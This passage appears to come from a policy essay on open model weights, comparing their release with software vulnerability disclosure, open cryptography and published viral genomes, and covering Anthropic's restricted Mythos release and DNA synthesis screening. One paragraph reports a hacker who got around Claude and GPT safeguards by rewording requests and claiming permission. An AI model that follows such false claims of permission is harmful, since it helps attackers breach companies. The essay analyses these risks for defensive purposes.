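Publication helps moderately skilled attackers the most, because the most skilled would have discovered the knowledge themselves and the least skilled can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

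The third condition is easy to apply too broadly. A research team could argue that another team will soon publish the same thing, so its decision makes no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every team could justify publishing by pointing to the others. AI developers can do the same when they judge a release only against their competitors' latest models.

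### Applying the conditions to weights

A published flaw becomes less useful to attackers as users patch their systems. If it affects a million computers, and half of those still vulnerable get the patch each month, fewer than 1,000 remain vulnerable after ten months.

A published model that can find flaws differs from a published flaw because it remains useful to attackers after any particular flaw is repaired. Once vendors have fixed everything an attacker found with it, the attacker can use it on another program or the next version of the same one. Releasing such a model is closer to publishing every flaw it can find, in all software at once, without notifying any vendor.

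| Condition | A flaw in one program | Weights of a model that finds flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A fix exists | Usually | For most flaws it finds, but not for the model itself |
| The fix spreads quickly | Often, through automatic updates | Unevenly, because many vendors have to repair their software at the same time |
| Attackers would have got it anyway | Often | Only if they could train a similar model or download one elsewhere |

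The model's value to attackers can still fall, even if its capabilities don't, because defenders can use it too. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a month that the model could find, and repair 20% of the existing ones each month. The total settles at 500, where repairs match additions. If programmers also run the model on new code before releasing it and catch 90 of the 100 new flaws, the total settles at 50, which leaves attackers a tenth as many to find.

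The best argument for treating released weights like a published software vulnerability applies only to cybersecurity. A software update cannot protect a woman whose former partner uses an image model to make fake sexual pictures of her.

The third condition is usually the weakest for a leading model. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that published weights help people who can't afford to train a model themselves. The Goldilocks zone for a large open model probably includes ransomware gangs, which can rent chips but couldn't pay for the training. A major intelligence agency may be above the zone because it has its own models, and a beginner who can't run the model is below it.

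Notifying the developer privately does little to fix weaknesses in an open model itself. If a researcher reports a way around GLM-5.3's safeguards, Zhipu can improve its next version but can't patch the copies people already have.

### When several people find the same flaw at once

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until attackers find it themselves. For a long time, attackers probably rarely found any particular flaw. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes a study of more than 200 zero-day flaws, in which the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. At that rate, keeping a flaw private for 90 days is fairly safe, and the third condition is weaker than Shevlane and Dafoe suggest.

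AI has changed how some software flaws are disclosed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page now tells people to treat any flaw they found with AI as public. The kernel's security team has found that several researchers tend to report the same AI-found flaw at about the same time, often on the same day. Attackers can use the same tools. The page still asks people to withhold the code that triggers the flaw, which maintainers can request privately. For flaws that are still secret, the team normally delays releasing a finished fix by no more than seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

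Other maintainers have similar doubts about long embargoes, the periods during which everyone involved agrees to keep a flaw secret. Stanley, who handles reports for several large open-source projects with a 90-day limit, writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that the process is "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. Coopersmith (2026), replying in the same discussion, notes that maintainers of Linux and of three programs that look up internet addresses seem to agree.

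The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a five-day embargo that failed. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret while they prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had found the same kind of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

Economic theory gives some support to faster disclosure in these circumstances. In the model in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, releasing an update, which also discloses the flaw, can be the best policy only if attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. AI makes that search easier, but it doesn't make hospitals install updates any sooner, so the third condition has become easier to meet without much improvement in the second. Faster disclosure may now be the less harmful choice,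 though users are still worse off than they were when a flaw could stay secret for three months.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic applied something like coordinated disclosure to a whole model. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Instead of offering the model to the public, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

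Early access served as the private notice, and the partners used the time to patch their own software. The equivalent of publication would come when the public could get a comparable model, from Anthropic or from someone else, so Anthropic did not control the deadline. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) projected that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months.

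Individual flaws went through ordinary coordinated disclosure. For many that were still unpatched, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches.

Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

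| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws patched | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without fully checking them. Anthropic explained that most of the 90-day period remained and that it had probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies that repaired their own code did better. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

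Schneier, a prominent critic of the programme, objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic asks people to trust figures it won't document. He also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. The complaint about trust is fair, although any embargo creates this problem, and the hashes will eventually let outsiders check some of the claims. His view of the model's ability is harder to accept, because Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

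The programme also reached few of the people who needed it. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, for a total of roughly 200, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. In October it opened a wider scheme, in which security professionals can apply for three levels of access. A vendor that learns of a flaw in its own software can protect all its users, but a small hospital outside the programme had to wait for its suppliers.

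### Whether open models make the restriction pointless

On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary. By late June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, considered it futile to keep dangerous models from attackers, because open models were already useful for many kinds of hacking and were improving quickly. He argued that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model of this class on a home computer, and focus on strengthening defences.

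Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was not very skilled and often gave only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got past these by rewording the requests and claiming to have permission. Uren believes the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model, on a private machine.

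This is good evidence that ordinary hacking doesn't require the best models, and that safeguards on closed models often fail. It is less informative about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because it could find unknown flaws and build attacks on them. Uren concedes that Kimi 2.5, the open model whose test results he cites, was weaker at those tasks than the closed models of its time, so when he wrote, the restriction was still keeping some capability from attackers.

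GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu published in August, nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own exploit tests, so Anthropic's estimate that defenders had six to 12 months from June was too long. The restriction on Mythos Preview gave the partners between four and five months, about as long as the longest wait under the 90- and 45-day convention. It was therefore worthwhile as an embargo for the flaws that vendors patched in that time, if users also installed the patches. Nobody has published a count of the flaws GLM-5.3 could exploit that were still open when its weights were released.

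## Comparison with open cryptography

Cryptographers publish the methods that keep bank payments and private messages secret, even though criminals can study those methods too. This openness has produced better encryption, and the American government largely failed to control the spread of encryption. Supporters of open weights can cite both facts, but publication works in cryptography for reasons that only partly apply to AI models.

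### Why publishing a method can strengthen it

A computer encrypts a message by scrambling it with a method, called a cipher, and a secret number, called a key. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key, an idea cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing the cipher means re-equipping everyone who uses it.

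If a cipher's security depends on the key, its designers lose little by publishing the design, and outsiders can look for mistakes before people rely on it. The makers of the Mifare Classic, a contactless card used on public transport in London and the Netherlands, kept its cipher secret. In 2008, when millions of passengers were already carrying the cards, researchers worked out the cipher from the chips and broke it.

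In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers anywhere to submit designs for a cipher to replace DES, its ageing standard. It published 15 of them and asked everyone, including the competing teams, to attack them. At the first conference, in 1998, other cryptographers found a weakness in a candidate called Magenta soon after hearing it presented. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and in 2000 picked the design by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the next year. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher since.

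Publication helps only if people act on what outsiders find. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that a random-number generator in another NIST standard could contain a back door, but the security company RSA kept the generator as the default in one of its products until 2013.

### What AES was worth

*The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996–2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018), a study commissioned by NIST, estimated that AES had benefited the American economy by more than $250 billion. The researchers asked organisations that make or use encryption what costs they would have faced if NIST had not developed AES, then scaled up the answers to the whole economy.

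The result depends heavily on that scaling, and on how well managers can imagine a world without AES. Companies could have used one of the other finalists, but might have spent years disagreeing about which. Much of the value of AES comes from everyone using the same cipher, which lets a phone from one company connect securely to a server from another. Open models don't need a common standard to be useful, so the figure is a poor guide to their value. The figure also leaves out the harm criminals do with encryption.

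### How the United States tried to control encryption

After the Second World War, the American government treated encryption as a weapon. Companies needed a licence to export it, and in the 1990s they could easily get one for mass-market software only if the keys were short, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so short keys are much easier to find by trying them all. The last column of the table below assumes a computer that tries a billion keys a second.

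| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (typical export limit) | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits (shortest AES key) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government investigated Zimmermann for exporting a weapon without a licence, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book. The export rules covered software on a disk but not a printed book, so anyone abroad could buy a copy and scan it.

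Foreign companies were also free to sell strong encryption. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. American companies complained that export controls were reducing their sales without making anyone safer, and the government gave up most of the controls in January 2000. Companies could then export consumer products with keys of any length after a single review, and programmers could post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

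The export controls weakened security long after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the weak encryption made for export, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

A government trying to control open weights would face some of the same problems as one trying to control cryptography, because companies in several countries release such weights. But training a leading model takes a great many chips, which are easier to control than ideas, while a talented student can design a cipher without special equipment.

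### What the courts decided about code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher called Snuffle in the early 1990s. The State Department said he needed an arms-export licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal district court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get government permission before speaking. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one.

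*Bernstein v. United States* ended without settling whether code is speech, though people often cite it as if it had. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules, the rehearing never took place, and a district judge dismissed the case in 2003. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

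Governments can still restrict protected speech if they have a good enough reason. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on encryption code.

These cases leave the status of model weights open. The *Bernstein* panel limited its opinion to source code and did not consider object code, which machines run and people can hardly read. Weights are more like object code, because nobody can read an idea directly from a list of three trillion numbers, but researchers do share weights to study them. Even if a court treated weights as speech, it could still allow a narrow restriction on a model with a proven dangerous ability.

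### What encryption costs the police

Encryption protects criminals' messages as well as everyone else's. In 2024 European police chiefs called for action against the spread of end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message. They argued that a company that can't see its users' messages can't report child abuse or answer a court order. The complaint is reasonable, since a warrant is little use if only the suspect has the key.

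The size of the problem is harder to establish. The FBI said it could not open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in one year, but The Washington Post reported in 2018 that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Police can also sometimes get around encryption. French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug gangs, and their work led to thousands of arrests.

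Most cryptographers oppose giving the police a special way to read encrypted data, because criminals and foreign spies could find it too. They don't deny that encryption helps some criminals, but they argue that weakening it would expose many more people to crime, while careful criminals would switch to another program.

### How model weights differ

Like model weights, an encryption method is non-rival, and nobody can recall it once it is public. The two differ in what their users can do to other people.

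A thief can use AES to hide messages from the police but not to read anyone else's. Ransomware gangs do use ordinary encryption to lock their victims' files, but they have to break in first, and a general-purpose model can help them do that.

Cryptography also makes defense far easier than attack. Lengthening a key from 128 to 129 bits doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key but adds almost none for the user. Open models' safeguards lack this advantage because attackers can remove them with little effort.

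Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's security should depend only on a secret key, which its owner can change, so the cipher itself can be published safely. A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps no comparable secret to protect the model's refusals. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data comes closer to meeting the principle, because that protection doesn't depend on secrecy.

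Inspection works less well for models too. A cryptographer can read the whole AES specification in an afternoon, and success for an attacker is exactly defined as recovering the key with less work than trying every possible key. No comparable method exists for examining billions of weights and showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Researchers can run the model and observe what it does, but they may find nothing because they asked the wrong question. Many outsiders test open models, but their work so far provides much weaker assurance than the years of attacks on AES.

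A broken cipher mostly harms people who still rely on it, and they can protect themselves by switching to a better one. Releasing a safer AI model doesn't offer the same protection, because copies of the unsafe one remain and can harm people who have never used it.

### Findings that companies withhold

Publishing a cipher is different from publishing a way to break one that people already use. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped to find, one on HAWK, a design for digital signatures, and the other on a shortened version of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. HAWK was still a candidate in a NIST competition for post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. The model took about 60 hours to develop the HAWK attack,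 according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the world is still choosing its next ones. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green adds that outsiders can easily check a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, by running the code. A claim to have sped up an attack somewhat, as with AES, is much harder to check.

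By contrast, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms when they reported weaknesses in cryptography already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, issued after they had told the American government, they said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and they promised to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

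A delay makes sense here because nobody can repair a widely used algorithm with one update. Banks, browser developers and phone makers all have to replace it in products that must keep working with each other. Even after they do, someone who recorded encrypted messages earlier may be able to read them once an attack becomes practical.

The joint statement cites a position on this that the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had set out the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports holding back discoveries that threaten deployed systems while people assess and fix them. It opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries could make the same discoveries and because people come to trust ciphers that survive attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is standard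 among cryptographers.

Secrecy also had drawbacks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) describes how experts tried to guess which algorithm was affected. One looked at which methods the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, had told people to replace, and inferred an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which are commonly used to agree on keys and sign data. As this inference illustrates, attackers can also learn where to look from a warning precise enough to help defenders. Soghoian also worries that frightened organisations will upgrade in a hurry and break important systems.

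On 7 December The New York Times reported that the weakness was indeed in elliptic curve cryptography. Tangermann (2026) writes in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* that the newspaper's sources said Anthropic had known of it since at least October and OpenAI had replicated it in November. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds that the flaw is in a weaker version of the method but can be exploited without a quantum computer.

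Even a confirmed "break" may not let anyone read messages. The best published general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack took 2¹¹⁰, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years. The same machine would finish a 2⁸⁰-step attack in two weeks. Neither the companies nor the government has said how many steps the new attack takes.

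Cryptographers have kept an attack secret before. By 1974, IBM's designers of DES knew of a technique called differential cryptanalysis, and they kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA. Academic researchers published the technique around 1990, so the secret lasted roughly 16 years. In 2026 a second company apparently reached the same result within weeks or months, although it may have known there was something to find.

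Accounts differ on how far the government has gone beyond delaying publication. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused it, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). The sources said the NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. By 8 December the agency was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

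A pause would go further than Goldwasser recommends, and its value depends on how soon others can do the same work. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. If one of the leading open models, most of which are Chinese, becomes able to find the same weaknesses, keeping the original attack secret would protect very little.

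## Comparison with published genetic sequences

Biologists publish the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, and anyone can download them for free. Like model weights, these files are non-rival, and nobody can recall them once they are public. But a sequence can't infect anyone until someone turns it into physical material, which gives companies and governments a later chance to intervene.

### From a text file to a molecule

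DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. Sequence data list these letters in order. Some viruses, including the one that causes COVID-19, store their genes in RNA, a related molecule that also has four units. The full sequence, or genome, of the COVID-19 virus has about 30,000 letters, so the file is smaller than most photographs.

Public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange new sequences every day. Researchers use them to design tests, trace outbreaks and develop vaccines. On 11 January 2020, a team led by the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the first genome of the new coronavirus. The American company Moderna and government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days later, without needing a sample of the virus. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March.

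Open data also make biological AI possible. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on public databases. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes a University of Cambridge vaccine as the first designed entirely by AI. Its developers hope it will protect against whole families of viruses.

A researcher can order DNA online by sending the sequence to a synthesis company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories instead make DNA themselves with a benchtop synthesiser. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls synthesis a "key choke point" because it is where digital designs become physical. It isn't the only obstacle to making a virus, since turning DNA into one also takes laboratory skill.

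### Three disputes over publication

In 2005 American researchers finished sequencing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed perhaps 50 million people, and a government laboratory used the sequence to rebuild it. *Nature* and *Science* were about to publish the results when the US health secretary asked a new advisory board on biosecurity to review them. The board voted unanimously for publication because the findings could help scientists prepare for future pandemics. The board could not stop the journals, and the editor of *Science* said he would have published against its advice unless the government had classified the work.

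The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called the 2005 decision to publish the 1918 flu virus's genetic sequence "extremely foolish" in The New York Times. Nobody is known to have misused the sequence since. This is only modest reassurance, because few people had the skill to use it in 2005. The US government put the rebuilt virus on its list of tightly controlled pathogens, and in 2010 researchers found that the 2009 swine flu vaccine protected mice from the 1918 virus.

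The next dispute was about experiments that made a virus more dangerous. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December the same advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals delayed publication, and leading flu researchers paused such experiments.

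In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO), attended mostly by flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board looked at revised versions in March and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. It cited clearer evidence that the results would help health officials monitor bird flu, and a new government policy for overseeing such research. Withholding details was also impractical because nobody had set up a way to give them only to those who needed them. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence, and both papers were out by June. People then argued about whether governments should pay for such experiments, and from 2014 to 2017 the United States stopped funding some of them.

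Journals, rather than any government, decided whether to publish the horsepox study. A team at the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus from DNA bought from a commercial supplier, with money from a company that wanted to develop a vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but it is related to smallpox, which health workers had eradicated by 1980. Two journals rejected the paper, though not necessarily for safety reasons. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after its committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks and that the paper did not specifically help anyone make smallpox.

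Critics replied that the benefit was small because safe smallpox vaccines already existed, and that the paper would make it easier for others to build related viruses. The company continued developing its vaccine. As in the unilateralist's curse, the paper could be published as long as one journal was willing, whatever the others thought.

### What synthesis companies can check

A synthesis company can still refuse to make a dangerous sequence after a journal has published it. The company compares each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the order matches, its staff check who the customer is and why they want the material. According to ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, US guidance recommends that suppliers verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives such a sequence and keep records of the transfer.

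Customer checks matter because most matches are innocent. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from a would-be terrorist, and its software flags 1% of the harmless ones. The staff must then investigate about 1,000 orders to find the terrorist's. They can clear a known vaccine laboratory quickly and spend more time on a customer with no address or employer.

Companies began screening voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists showed they could make poliovirus chemically. Private groups developed screening software in the following years, and the US government published its first guidance in 2010.

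Screening coverage is still poor. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening procedures that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is higher than this suggests, because the largest suppliers generally screen and others may do so without announcing it. But stated procedures can also fail. The paper cites a test in which most of the suppliers tested, including most of those in the industry's own screening group, sent sensitive material to an organisation that researchers had invented.

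In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, set targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, a criminal who picked a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of success. A criminal who could try three suppliers without consequences would have a 63% chance. If the first refusal led to an arrest, the chance would stay at 28%. Reporting refused orders to the police can therefore add as much protection as better software.

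The calculation also assumes that the criminal doesn't know which suppliers are lax, so Monrad and colleagues want enough secrecy to keep people from finding out. This is the opposite of Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography. It is also a weakness, because outsiders can't fully check a system that depends on such secrecy.

Screening also has a free-rider problem. A supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner, while everyone gets the protection that other suppliers pay for. This helps explain why American DNA manufacturers want a law that covers their competitors. In June 2026, some of their leaders signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Screening is a safeguard against misuse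 of the AI companies' models, and other businesses would pay for it.

### The rules in late 2026

A stricter US policy, published on 5 November 2026, requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers mostly vouched for themselves under the previous rules, but NIST, the US standards agency, will now test their screening systems. Suppliers must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

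New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

The policy doesn't cover people who use private money. They carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A terrorist is also unlikely to apply for a federal grant, so the policy works against terrorism mainly if suppliers decide to screen all their customers.

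In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) quotes biosecurity researchers, who welcomed the policy but named other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that benchtop machines already in use are exempt and that some ways of altering a pathogen don't require synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for its new duties.

Other governments have moved more slowly.

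| Place | State of the rules | Who they cover or would cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Funding condition, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science money |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Suppliers and customers |
| New Zealand | Stalled bill | Private suppliers |
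| China and India | No national screening policy | Nobody, though some large Chinese suppliers screen voluntarily |

Most of these descriptions come from Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026). EU ministers first debated the proposed law in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. British ministers are considering a legal duty to screen, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

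A bill in the US Senate would go further than the November policy. It would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and require audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that such a law could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. One large market can therefore raise standards abroad, but a determined criminal could still look for a supplier the law doesn't cover.

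### Sharing data by degrees

In 2012, critics of the H5N1 papers had no practical way to share sensitive details with only some people, but by 2025 researchers had developed one. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign proteins of concern so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. Screening software missed thousands of the redesigned versions.

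The researchers treated this much like a software vulnerability. They told the affected companies privately and worked with four DNA suppliers to develop patches before publishing, as Horvitz describes in *The Paraphrase Project*. The updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The study was done entirely on computers, so it did not establish that any of the redesigned proteins would do harm.

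*Science* published the findings, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, controls access to the sensitive data and code. It sorts them into tiers by how dangerous they could be. Researchers who apply for access explain how they plan to use the files, and those it approves sign an agreement not to share them. The arrangement allows for wider release if the files become less dangerous.

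In economic terms, this turns a public good into a club good, with admission based on identity and purpose instead of a fee. It suits data that only a few specialists need, but one dishonest or careless member could leak the files permanently.

A 2026 proposal would apply the same idea to biological data used to train AI. It has five levels, and the strictest rules would cover a small amount of data that could substantially help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. More than 100 researchers endorsed it, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), and its designers want most biological data to stay open. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the tools themselves, with stricter checks on users of riskier tools.

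Restrictions could delay urgent work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires both proposals, suggests that the data levels might have restricted many early studies of how mutations changed the coronavirus. The genome would probably have remained open, so Moderna could still have started its vaccine. But scientists tracking new variants also needed the mutation studies, and a week spent on an application does more harm in a pandemic than in an ordinary year. A government could relax the levels in an emergency if it had decided beforehand who could do so.

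Developers can also leave dangerous data out of the training data for a model they intend to release, as some do with language models. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, trained its open biological model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Other researchers have since restored some of the ability the model lacked as a result.

### Whether weights have a similar checkpoint

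People also need hardware to use a file of weights. Few own enough chips to run the largest models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so most have to use someone else's. For these models, the nearest equivalent of a synthesis company is a cloud company.

How much a cloud company can check depends on what it sells. If it runs the model and charges by the token, it can read requests and block dangerous ones, much as a DNA synthesis company examines orders. If it rents out chips, it can check who the customer is and how many chips they use, but usually not what they ask the model. A criminal can also look for a less careful cloud company, as they can with DNA suppliers.

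Models that run on ordinary machines have no comparable checkpoint. Nobody has to approve what a person does with Meta's Muse Glimmer on a home computer. The closest biological comparison is a benchtop synthesiser, but that machine makes only DNA or RNA, so its manufacturer can build in a check on every job. A graphics card multiplies numbers for games, films and weather forecasts as well as language models. It would be much harder to design a card that blocked only dangerous requests, and the millions of cards already in use would not have the check.

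The checkpoint for large models may also be temporary. If the memory needed for a given level of ability halved every year, an ability that takes three terabytes today would fit in 24 gigabytes, the memory of a good home graphics card, after seven years. If it halved every six months, this would take three and a half years.

DNA synthesis companies can screen orders for biological misuse even when the model runs in private. Someone who gets a dangerous design from an open model still has to make it, and may have to order DNA to do so. If Dario Amodei is right that biology favours attackers, stopping them at this stage is especially valuable. In the earlier formula for expected harm, better screening lowers Δs, the amount by which the model raises an attempt's chance of success, without restricting the model.

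Cyberattacks and faked images don't need anything like synthetic DNA. An attacker can use working ransomware as soon as a model has written it. The remaining checkpoints are the victim's defences and, later, the exchange where the attacker tries to turn the ransom into cash.

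## Policies that fit each kind of problem

Economists have a usual remedy for each kind of problem that open weights can involve, but none of them fits a downloadable file perfectly.

| Problem | Usual remedy | Applied to open weights | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public good that too few people pay for | Public money | Grants for durable safeguards and open models | The money may also speed up a dangerous release |
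| An externality | A tax or liability | A charge on releases, or damages for victims | The harm is hard to estimate beforehand and to trace afterwards |
| A shared resource that people use up | A collective limit | A ceiling on total risk or on dangerous abilities | Developers in other countries can ignore it |
| An irreversible choice under uncertainty | Delay | Tests before release | The tests may miss the danger, or a rival may release first |

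### Taxing the harm

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to other people. In the ransomware example, a release earns the developer $1 million and costs others $3 million, so a $3 million tax would stop the release. A developer that expected to earn $5 million would pay the tax and release the model, which would be the right outcome because the release is worth more than the harm it does.

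A government would have to charge this tax at release, based on a forecast of the harm, because nobody can count what people later do with their copies. In the ransomware example, the forecast could be anywhere from about $37,000 to $243 million. A tax at the bottom of that range would change nothing, and one at the top would stop nearly every release.

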